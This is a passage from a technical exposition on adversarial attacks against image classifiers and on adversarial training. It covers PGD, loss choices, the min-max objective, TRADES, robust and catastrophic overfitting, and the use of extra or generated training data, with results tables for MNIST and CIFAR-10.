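Changing the loss made a larger difference in the same comparison. The best fixed-step version of the attack reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy and to 50.42% with the margin loss, which is the margin with its sign reversed.

Cross-entropy can fail when a network is very confident. Let p_j be the probability that the network assigns to class j. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

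−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ p_j∇z_j,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. If p_y is close to 1, every coefficient is close to zero, and the computer may round the whole gradient to exactly zero. Taking the sign normally rescues a small gradient, but the sign of zero is zero, so PGD doesn't move. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 can produce this failure without changing a single prediction. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero in almost every coordinate, and simply dividing its scores by a constant made PGD far more effective.

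The margin loss avoids this problem. Very large or small scores can still distort it, so Croce and Hein divide it by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores. They call the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. It did about as well as the margin loss on average (50.47%), but its failures were less severe.

The average difference between losses comes partly from defences whose gradients mislead the attack. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) report in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* that cross-entropy and the margin loss work about equally well for most models. They also describe a weakness of both losses. Suppose an input has one value and three classes, with linear scores. Moving left eventually changes the prediction to class 2. Moving right raises the score of class 1, but never enough to overtake the correct class within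 the budget. A run that starts on the right climbs towards class 1 and ends at the edge of the budget without causing an error. If a random start is equally likely to fall on either side, at least one of two starts succeeds 75% of the time.

MultiTargeted aims each start at a different wrong class t by maximising the logit difference z_t − z_y, where y is the correct class. On a linear classifier this always finds an error if one exists, because each difference is linear and so has no local maximum below the global one. In a million trials with random three-class linear classifiers, ordinary PGD with two starts found 96.16% of the errors that existed.

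Gowal and colleagues found that the popular combination of sign steps, cross-entropy loss and a fixed step size of about ε/10 was suboptimal on every dataset and model they tested. They usually begin with the margin loss and the Adam optimiser, which scales each coordinate's step by its recent gradients, and reduce the step size twice during the run. They advise tuning these choices with a single start and using the remaining computation for restarts.

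### One hundred thousand random starts

PGD is not guaranteed to find the highest loss, so Mądry and colleagues tested how much its result depends on the starting point. They took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each image, until the loss in each run levelled off. They tested both ordinarily trained networks and networks trained on PGD examples.

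For each image and network, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They were much lower on the networks trained on PGD examples, but just as concentrated. The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as two random points in the allowed set would be. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, that distance is about 1.4 in ℓ2. The angles between the changes to the image were close to 90 degrees, as they are for random directions in so many dimensions.

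Along the line between two end points, the loss fell towards the middle and rose again, but it stayed well above the loss at a random point. The two-value example has a similar dip between its two maxima, which lie at opposite corners. On the line between them, δ₂ = −δ₁ and the loss is 3δ₁².

### The first-order adversary conjecture

From these results, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find significantly better maxima than PGD. PGD would then be a "universal" first-order adversary, and a network that withstood it would withstand every other gradient-based attack. They compared limiting attackers to gradients with the assumption in cryptography that attackers have limited computing power. They considered this class of attacks broad enough to matter because nearly all practical optimisation in machine learning relies on gradients.

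Madry et al. conceded that isolated maxima with much higher losses could still exist. Random starts are a weak test for these. For 100,000 starts to have a 95% chance of hitting the region that leads to a given maximum, that region must fill about 0.003% of the allowed set. In high dimensions, even a wide region can fill far less than that. A region that spans half the allowed range of every value in a CIFAR-10 image fills 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the set, or about one part in 10⁹²⁵.

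Maxima with similar losses can also produce different predictions. If the maxima around an image lie near the decision boundary, a slightly higher loss can turn a correct prediction into an error. Five images per dataset are too few to rule out exceptions among the other test images, and an exception rate of 1% would change robust accuracy by one percentage point.

Later attacks on the networks that Mądry and colleagues released tested the conjecture more directly, and for the CIFAR-10 network it was nearly right. Gowal and colleagues measured 45.18% accuracy on that network with 10 starts of 20 steps and 44.51% with 180 starts of 1,000 steps. The MultiTargeted attack reduced accuracy to 44.05% using the same number of gradients as the larger attack. It found errors that the 180 ordinary starts had missed, but the net difference was only about 46 of the 10,000 test images.

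Gradient-based attacks had more difficulty on MNIST. Croce and Hein measured 90.57% accuracy with APGD, but Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, reduced it to 88.56%. Gowal and colleagues reached 88.21% on the same network with ordinary PGD, but needed 1,800 starts of 1,000 steps each. PGD could find the errors, but only from a small share of the starts. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the network's scores being far from linear around the test images, unlike the nearly linear scores of the CIFAR-10 networks.

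Both networks had been trained on PGD examples, so the conjecture has much less support for defences built in other ways, where following the gradient may fail from every starting point.

### An error within the budget, or the nearest error

Unlike DeepFool, PGD does not estimate the distance to the nearest error. In the two-value example, the highest loss within a budget of ε is 3ε² once ε is above 1/3, so the nearest error is at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.58. PGD with a budget of 1 ends at (1, −1), which proves that an error exists within a distance of 1 but not that one exists within 0.58.

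With a budget of 0.5, the highest loss is 0.75, so there are no errors to find and PGD correctly finds none. PGD also finds none when it starts from the origin with a budget of 1, although errors exist within that budget, and a reader of its output cannot tell the two cases apart. DeepFool would also fail from the origin, because its steps follow the gradient, which keeps the two coordinates equal, and no point with equal coordinates is an error.

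Random starts can therefore help both kinds of attack, but a minimum-norm attack has no fixed budget to draw them from. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced the FAB attack, which draws each new start at half the distance from the original image to the closest adversarial example found so far. Croce and Hein included both FAB and APGD in AutoAttack, partly because attacks with similar overall success rates often succeed on different images.

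The two approaches also produce different adversarial examples. DeepFool stops once the prediction changes, usually near the boundary. PGD can continue past the boundary as long as the loss rises, so the network often gets its examples badly wrong.

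## The first experiments in training against projected gradient descent

In the DeepFool experiments, the networks trained on the same altered images for all five passes through the data. Mądry and colleagues instead recomputed the attack against the current network at every training step. They began by defining what a robust network should achieve.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on unaltered images low. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker alter each image first:

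minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where the average runs over images x with correct labels y. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published on them from 1939. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, which PGD tries to solve. The outer minimisation is training. Training on FGSM examples fits the same scheme, with a linear approximation in place of the inner problem.

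The objective is attractive because if the highest loss within the budget is below log 2 for an image, no allowed change makes the network misclassify it. A low loss under PGD does not guarantee this, because PGD may miss the maximum.

The trainer and the attacker also use the same loss, which suits the trainer better. A misclassified example always has a cross-entropy loss of at least log 2, so lowering the average loss lowers an upper bound on the error rate. An attacker who raises the loss raises that bound, but not necessarily the error rate. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue for abandoning the shared objective and report that methods built on it have not produced enough robustness.

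### The training loop

Adversarial training with PGD repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of N training images with their labels.
2. For each image x, draw a random starting change δ from the allowed set.
3. Hold the weights fixed and take K steps of PGD on δ.
4. Hold δ fixed and compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the weights, using the correct label y.
5. Average these gradients over the batch and move the weights against the average: θ ← θ − η · (1/N) Σ ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y), where η is the learning rate.
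6. Discard the altered images and return to step 1.

The network trained only on adversarially altered images. Mądry and colleagues used one random start per image in each pass through the data, since the next pass would use a new start. They took 40 steps on MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, and 7 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255.

A seven-step attack adds seven rounds of backpropagation to every weight update. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, timed an ℓ2 version of adversarial training on a 50-layer CIFAR-10 network. It took 9.1 hours on two graphics cards, compared with 1.2 hours for ordinary training.

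### Danskin's theorem

Step 4 treats δ as a constant, although the worst δ depends on the weights and will shift when they move. A theorem that Danskin published in 1967 gives conditions under which this is correct. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss within the budget. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is continuous and exactly one change δ* attains the maximum, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

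The trainer can therefore find the worst input, freeze it, and differentiate as usual.

A two-class linear model with margin w·x makes this concrete. The worst change in ℓ∞ is δ* = −ε · sign(w), which leaves a margin of

w·x − ε(|w₁| + … + |w_n|).

Differentiating this with respect to w_j gives x_j − ε · sign(w_j), which is the j-th value of the altered image. Holding the altered image fixed and differentiating w·(x + δ*) gives the same answer. The two derivatives can differ only when some weight is zero. The attacker can then change the corresponding input value in either direction with the same result, so the worst change is not unique.

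Deep networks break the conditions in several ways. Most use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so the gradient jumps at zero. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of a group of values, causes similar jumps. Mądry and colleagues argued that the set of points where these jumps occur has zero volume and that training will in practice never land on one.

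PGD also finds local maxima, while the theorem requires the global maximum. They answered that a local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller region, so the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region. This is true, but it guarantees progress only against that weaker attacker. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem "does not strictly apply" when the maximum is approximate, and relies on the method's good results in practice.

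Ties between several worst inputs turned out to be the more awkward problem. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that stepping against the gradient at any one of the tied inputs lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, produced a counterexample. A simple case of the same kind has two weights, a and b, and two possible changes to the input, with losses

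1 + 2a + b and 1 − 2a + b.

At a = b = 0, both losses equal 1. The first loss has gradient (2, 1), and a step of size η against that gradient changes the first loss to 1 − 5η and the second to 1 + 3η. The worst-case loss is the larger of the two, so it rises however small the step is, although lowering b alone would have reduced both.

The slip is in the proof of the corollary, which shows that the worst-case loss rises when the weights move along the gradient and concludes that it falls when they move the other way. That inference is valid when there is a single worst input, but when two or more inputs tie for worst, the loss can rise in both directions.

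Latorre and colleagues proposed generating several adversarial examples per image and combining their gradients. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the method as a search for the best weighted mix. In the example above, the best mix is half of each gradient, (0, 1), and stepping against it lowers both losses. Early in training on CIFAR-10, their method raised robustness faster than PGD training did for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a common layer that rescales a network's internal values). PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and they could not explain why.

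Exact ties may be rare, but the experiment with 100,000 random starts found many separate maxima with almost the same loss around each image. A training step of ordinary size could therefore lower the loss at one maximum and raise it at another. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* also reports cases where alternating between attack and training never converges. The theorem gives a reason to try this loop, but the evidence that it works came from experiments, in which Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily throughout training on both datasets.

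### The results

The MNIST network was small, with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. After normal training, it correctly classified 99.2% of the unaltered test images and 6.4% of those altered by FGSM. After training against PGD, it correctly classified 98.8% of the unaltered images and 89.3% of those altered by the strongest attack tested, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

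For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a residual network and a version with layers ten times as wide. They trained each on unaltered images, on FGSM examples and on PGD examples. The attacks in the table had full access to the network and a budget of 8/255:

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Simple | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
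| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered its clean accuracy by about 8 points. It also protected the network much better against attackers without access to its weights. The network's accuracy was 86.0%, close to its clean accuracy, on images altered to fool an ordinarily trained copy, and 64.2% on images altered to fool a second PGD-trained copy.

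The MNIST network did so much better partly because a simple brightness threshold can protect MNIST images. Mądry and colleagues found that the network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters had become thresholds, which output zero for any pixel below a certain brightness. Since nearly every MNIST pixel is close to 0 or 1, a change of 0.3 cannot move it across a threshold in the middle. Accuracy dropped sharply once the budget rose a little above 0.3. Thresholds are much less useful on CIFAR-10 because photographs contain every shade in between.

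Adversarial training had produced the thresholds without anyone programming them. When Mądry and colleagues built the same features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled the networks on every test image.

### Label leaking and the failure of FGSM training

The networks trained on FGSM examples had the strangest results in the table. The wide network was more accurate on FGSM-attacked images (95.1%) than on clean ones (90.3%), but PGD reduced its accuracy to zero.

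Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) reported in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that a network trained on FGSM images can classify them more accurately than clean images. After they trained an Inception v3 network on a mixture of clean and FGSM images from ImageNet, it classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM images, depending on the perturbation budget. They called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient and alters the image in a simple, predictable way, so the network can learn to recognise the alteration and infer the label from it. By their definition, a label has leaked when the network classifies an image correctly after an attack that used the true label, but wrongly after one that did not.

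They tested this explanation with an attack that didn't use the label. It took one step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, rather than away from the correct class. A network trained and tested this way had 77.3% accuracy on clean images and 72.0% to 73.4% on altered ones, so the anomaly disappeared. It also disappeared under an iterative attack, presumably because many small steps give less predictable results. They then checked the MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, too few for anyone to have noticed.

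Mądry and colleagues blamed label leaking for the failure of FGSM training at large budgets. Kurakin and colleagues' results suggest this is only part of the reason. Their network trained with least-likely-class steps showed no leaking overall, but it was hardly safer against iterative attacks. At a budget of 8/255, an iterative attack towards the least likely class left it with 3.0% accuracy, compared with 1.8% for an ordinarily trained network. Against the basic iterative method, it did slightly worse than the ordinary network (23.5% compared with 26.4%).

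*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack had no access to the true labels, which suggests a broader cause. It also finds that loss gradients at related images can become negatively correlated after one-step training. Following the gradient from the clean image would then lower the loss instead of raising it.

Training may also give the loss the shape it had in the two-value example, where it rose at first along FGSM's path and then fell below its starting value. FGSM then steps past the peak, so the training loss is low even though the network has learned to defeat the attack without becoming robust.

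When the perturbation budget is small, the loss is often nearly linear across the whole allowed set. FGSM then finds almost the same examples as PGD, and Mądry and colleagues considered FGSM a reasonable attack to train against in this case. At larger budgets, one-step training needs some extra precaution. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2019) reports that starting from a random point and targeting the most confusing wrong class prevented label leaking.

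### How large the network must be

Kurakin and colleagues had also tried training on iterative examples. They gained no robustness, lost a significant amount of clean accuracy, and suggested that much larger models might be necessary. Mądry and colleagues had a geometric reason to expect that larger models would be needed. A straight line that separates two sets of points may still cut through the small squares around the points, which represent the allowed changes. Separating the squares takes a more complicated boundary, and a network needs more capacity to represent it.

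To test this on MNIST, they started with a network that had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 fully connected units, and kept doubling its size. Small networks that could classify digits after ordinary training learned nothing useful when trained against PGD with ε = 0.3, and predicted the same class for every image.

This collapse follows from the training objective. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability for every image has a loss of log 10, about 2.3, and no attacker can raise it. If a small network cannot bring its average worst-case loss below 2.3 by using the image, this constant output is the better solution. Larger networks could do better, and their loss on PGD examples fell with size.

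On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times as wide raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy by 7.9 points but its accuracy under 20-step PGD by only 2.1. The extra width therefore recovered much of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training but added little robustness. Kurakin and colleagues saw a more favourable trend on ImageNet when they varied the width of Inception v3 from half to double. In their wider adversarially trained networks, accuracy under one-step attacks was closer to clean accuracy. Under iterative attacks, the trend had exceptions, and accuracy remained below clean accuracy at every width.

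### "Within reach", and the public challenges

Mądry and colleagues wrote that their findings suggest "secure neural networks are within reach", but they called the robustness on CIFAR-10 significant but "still far from satisfactory". They expected larger networks and further work in the same direction to improve it. Their experiments showed only that two networks kept much of their accuracy against the strongest attacks the team ran. A gain of 2.1 points from a tenfold increase in width was weak evidence that CIFAR-10 would follow MNIST. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose later, and RobustBench lists several models at about 65%, but none of those reaches the MNIST figure.

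Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, invited anyone to try to break their network. They published the training code and architecture but kept the weights secret, and asked for altered copies of the 10,000 test images with no pixel changed by more than 0.3. They set the same task for CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, in *cifar10 challenge* (2017). After a few months they released the secret weights and opened a second leaderboard for white-box attacks.

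| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy, weights secret | 92.76% | 63.39% |
| First white-box leaderboard | 89.62% (November 2017) | 47.04% (December 2017) |
| Later white-box score | 88.00% (August 2021) | 44.71% (August 2018) |

On CIFAR-10, no listed entry in the first round beat the organisers' own attack, which they had built on a public network trained in the same way. When the organisers released the weights, the network's accuracy immediately fell another 16 points. Much of its apparent robustness had therefore depended on keeping the weights secret. On MNIST the drop was about 3 points.

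After that, the scores fell only slightly. In almost four years, entrants using at least six methods lowered the MNIST figure by 1.62 points, and more than half of that drop came in the first 14 months. The CIFAR-10 figure fell by 2.33 points in eight months, and about 1.8 of those points came from running the organisers' PGD attack with ten restarts. The original PGD results were slightly too high but close to the lowest that any listed entrant reached.

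## Later training experiments and what raised robust accuracy

After Mądry and colleagues published their results, many teams changed the loss, the data or the network and reported higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but their comparisons often changed several things at once. Later controlled experiments indicate that much of the progress came from simply stopping training at the right moment and adding training images, while the new losses contributed less than their inventors claimed.

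### TRADES

A network can fail on an attacked image for two reasons. Either it already misclassifies the unaltered image, or it classifies that image correctly but a decision boundary lies within the budget. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the share of images in the second group the boundary error, so that

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

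"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" gives an example in which lowering the error on clean inputs raises the error under attack. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches between two values at intervals of ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly makes no clean errors, but every input lies within ε of a switch, so an attacker who can move inputs by up to ε always succeeds. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong on half the inputs, with or without an attack.

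Their training method, TRADES, lets the trainer choose the balance. For each image it minimises

L(x, y) + β · [the maximum over allowed δ of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))],

where p(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_j log(p_j/q_j) is zero when two such lists agree and grows as they move apart. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images, and the second penalises answers that change under attack.

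If a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one, the clean loss is 0.105 and the divergence between the two predictions is 0.226. With β = 6, the total TRADES loss is 1.46. Mądry and colleagues' objective would count only the loss on the attacked image, which is 0.51. If the network had made the same wrong prediction on both images, with identical probabilities, the TRADES penalty would be zero, because it measures only the change between predictions.

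The attack uses PGD to maximize the divergence. The divergence is at its minimum at the clean image, so its gradient there is zero, and TRADES therefore adds a little random noise to the image before the first step. Neither the attack nor the penalty uses the correct label.

Zhang and colleagues varied β on a ResNet-18 network with a budget of 0.031, almost exactly 8/255:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
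|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only 6 more points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

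With β = 6, a wide network trained with TRADES reached 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 84.92% on clean images, compared with 47.04% and 87.30% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Running PGD for 1,000 steps lowered the TRADES network's accuracy only to 56.43%. An entry based on TRADES also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which drew about 2,000 submissions. Most readers at the time would have concluded that a better loss raised robust accuracy by almost ten points.

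### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks rarely get worse on test images when training continues, so engineers usually train for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that doing this in adversarial training substantially reduces robust accuracy on test images. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and measured accuracy under PGD after each epoch (one pass through the training images). They cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

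Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried, including SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes):

| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
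| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

For ImageNet, they took publicly released robust networks and simply went on training them.

This changes how to interpret the TRADES result, which came from a checkpoint saved before the end of training. When Rice and colleagues ran the TRADES code to completion, its robust accuracy dropped from 55.9% to 49.4%. When they stopped plain PGD training at its best checkpoint, a wide network reached 57.7% against Zhang and colleagues' 20-step attack, about a point above the TRADES result. Most of the apparent gain from the new loss had come from stopping training early.

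Choosing the checkpoint by its test accuracy is a form of cheating, since it uses the test images to select the model. Rice and colleagues instead set aside 1,000 training images and stopped when accuracy on those peaked. A ResNet-18 chosen this way reached 53.1% on the test set, only 0.2 percentage points below the best checkpoint's 53.3%.

They then tried the standard cures for overfitting on the same kind of network. Cutout blanks out a patch of each image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels:

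| Remedy | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Adding extra images was the only remedy that clearly beat early stopping. With smoother learning-rate schedules, the networks still overfitted and their peak robust accuracy was lower. Wider networks reached higher peaks but then declined in the same way. Rice and colleagues concluded that neither classical statistics nor newer theories of deep learning fully explain this overfitting.

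TRADES keeps a small advantage over plain PGD training on CIFAR-10 when each method is evaluated at its best checkpoint. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared the two under AutoAttack in *Robust Alignment*. On CIFAR-10, TRADES had 0.9 points higher robust accuracy with both a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-28-10, but its clean accuracy was two to three points lower. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, its robust accuracy was half a point lower with the small network and about the same with the large one.

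### The price of the attack steps

Each PGD step adds a forward and a backward pass to every weight update, and the steps cannot run in parallel because each starts from the previous one's result. Ten-step adversarial training therefore needs eleven forward-backward passes per update instead of one. Zhang and colleagues say the slowdown is usually more than tenfold.

Stopping each attack soon after it succeeds reduces the computation needed for adversarial training. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) stop PGD a set number of steps after the network first misclassifies an image, and run it to the end only on images the network keeps classifying correctly. Doldo and colleagues found that successful PGD runs on robust networks often need only two or three steps, so stopping early avoids much of the computation on images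 the network gets wrong.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues stopped PGD early mainly to improve accuracy. Late PGD steps push an image deep into the region of another class. Their experiments showed that the attacked images of the two classes then mix in the network's later layers, whereas images that barely cross the boundary do not. With early stopping, the researchers report better clean accuracy than with full PGD but only competitive robust accuracy. If these results hold, the min-max objective is stricter than training requires, because the example with the highest loss is not always the most useful one to learn from.

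Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019, removes the separate attack passes. A single backward pass computes the gradients for both the weights and the input, and the trainer uses them to update the weights and the perturbation at the same time. The trainer repeats each batch several times so that the perturbation builds up, and cuts the number of epochs by the same factor to keep total computation close to that of ordinary training. The drawback is that the weights change during the attack, so each perturbation fits a slightly outdated network.

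Fast adversarial training uses FGSM with a random start. It picks a random point in the allowed set, takes one step slightly longer than ε, clips the result back to the set and trains on it. Each update takes two forward and backward passes, compared with eleven for ten-step PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in 2020 that this can work at the usual ε for CIFAR-10, although the FGSM-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues had zero accuracy against PGD. Without the random start, FGSM moves nearly every image to a corner of the allowed set, and a network can learn to resist only the perturbations at those corners. The random start spreads the training examples over more of the set.

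### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can proceed normally for several epochs and then lose nearly all its robustness to PGD, while accuracy under the single-step attack stays high. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Robust overfitting is a different failure that also affects multi-step training and lowers accuracy gradually. Larger perturbation budgets make catastrophic overfitting more likely. In Lin (2025), *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, the randomly started FGSM training run with a budget of 16/255 collapsed in the ninth epoch.

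Lin traces the collapse to what he calls abnormal adversarial examples, training images on which the attack step lowers the loss instead of raising it, as FGSM's step did in the two-value example. Training on such an image distorts the decision boundary further, and a more distorted boundary produces more abnormal examples. In Lin's runs, their number rose sharply at the collapse. Penalizing the network for producing them prevented the collapse.

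His second explanation is that, during the collapse, some layers come to depend on what he calls pseudo-robust shortcuts, which defeat the single-step attack without making the network robust. To stop these shortcuts from working, he perturbs the weights during training, by different amounts in different layers. Lin also argues that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting all occur because the network memorises particular training patterns too strongly. He tested his remedies on small convolutional networks, wide networks and vision transformers, which makes it less likely that they depend on one architecture.

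At best, single-step adversarial training matches the robustness of multi-step training with a fraction of the computation. That still helps, because researchers can use the saved computation to train larger networks on more images.

### Unlabelled and generated images

Rice and colleagues added 500,000 small, unlabelled photographs to the CIFAR-10 training set, which has a tenth as many images. An ordinarily trained classifier labelled them, and the robust network then trained on both the real and the guessed labels. With early stopping, this raised accuracy under PGD from 53.3% to 59.8%. Accuracy still varied widely from one epoch to the next, even late in training, so keeping the last checkpoint could lose most of the gain.

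Carmon and colleagues had introduced this recipe in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, and their model scores 59.53% under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues measured 50.96% for a network of the same architecture trained with PGD on only the standard training images. The difference is almost nine points, and no change of loss that Wang and colleagues tested raised robust accuracy by nearly as much.

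*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes how to combine the recipe with TRADES. Labelled images contribute the usual two terms. For an unlabelled image, the ordinary classifier's prediction serves as the label, and the divergence term compares the robust network's prediction on the attacked image with the ordinary classifier's prediction on the unaltered one. The ordinary classifier stays fixed while the robust network is trained to match its predictions even under attack.

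Extra data helps robust accuracy more than clean accuracy, partly because robust accuracy has more room to improve. An ordinarily trained wide network already classifies about 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so 50,000 labelled images are nearly enough for that task. A robust network has to classify new images correctly under every allowed change, and the training curves of Rice and colleagues show that it resists attacks on training images far better than attacks on new ones. Training on more images helps narrow that gap.

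A student trained on a teacher's guessed labels has little chance of becoming much more accurate than the teacher on clean images. But even from a wrongly labelled image, the student can still learn to keep its answer the same when the image changes slightly. Theory also suggests that unlabelled data helps. In a simple statistical model, robust learning needs many more examples than ordinary learning, and unlabelled ones can make up the difference.

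Images from a generator work even better. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into images step by step, and can supply as many new ones as the trainer wants. In 2023 a team led by Zekai Wang trained on millions of such images and reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. The generator had learned from the CIFAR-10 training images, so the benefit cannot come from new photographs. A likelier explanation is that the network is rarely trained on the same image twice, so it has less opportunity to memorise.

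Robust accuracy rose by about 20 points, from 50.96% to 70.69%. The PGD-trained network that scored 50.96% classified 87.49% of clean images correctly, so its clean accuracy could have risen by at most 12.5 points. The 2023 model was also several times larger, so data does not account for the whole increase in robust accuracy. Larger networks and still more generated images later raised the record to 73.71%.

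### BETA and the attacker's objective

Other work returned to the mismatch between the loss and the error. One chapter of Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), develops the argument by Robey and colleagues that the attacker and the trainer should have different objectives.

Suppose a classifier has three classes, and one allowed change to an image leaves both wrong classes scoring 0.1 below the correct class. The prediction is still correct, but the cross-entropy loss is 1.03. Another allowed change leaves one wrong class scoring 0.1 above the correct class and the other scoring 3 below it. The prediction is now wrong, but the loss is only 0.77. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first change and misses the error.

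BETA, short for "best targeted attack", separates the two problems:

the attacker chooses δ and a wrong class j to maximise z_j(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ);

the trainer chooses the weights to minimise L(x + δ, y) at the δ that the attacker chose.

The attacker's objective is positive exactly when the network is wrong. In the example, the attacker picks the second change. In practice, BETA runs a separate attack toward each wrong class and keeps the best result, much like the MultiTargeted attack of Gowal and colleagues. CIFAR-10 requires nine attacks per image, so training takes considerably more computation unless each attack is short.

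Robey and colleagues compared BETA, run for 30 steps from a single start, with AutoAttack, which uses four attacks, 100 steps and five restarts. They reported that BETA matched the best existing attacks and that training with it avoided robust overfitting. The resulting networks were about as robust as those from standard adversarial training, so correcting the objective fixed a flaw in the theory but added little robustness. Early stopping already provides most of the practical benefit with far less computation.

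### Objectives and modules from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly looks for gains of a point or two. Two papers from 2026 show how hard these are to establish. Wang and colleagues propose a new objective, RAAT. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, add a small module called A3 to an existing network. Both teams trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, and each ran its own version of plain PGD training for comparison:

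| Team | Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | PGD training | 82.92% | 51.81% | 46.74% |
| Wang | MART | 77.93% | 53.61% | 46.70% |
| Wang | Cons-AT | 83.42% | 53.20% | 47.72% |
| Wang | RAAT | 83.69% | 54.55% | 47.94% |
| Gonçalves | PGD training | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| Gonçalves | A3, module off when tested | 85.11% | 51.56% | 46.72% |
| Gonçalves | A3 | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |

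The PGD column uses 10 steps for Wang's networks and 20 for Gonçalves's.

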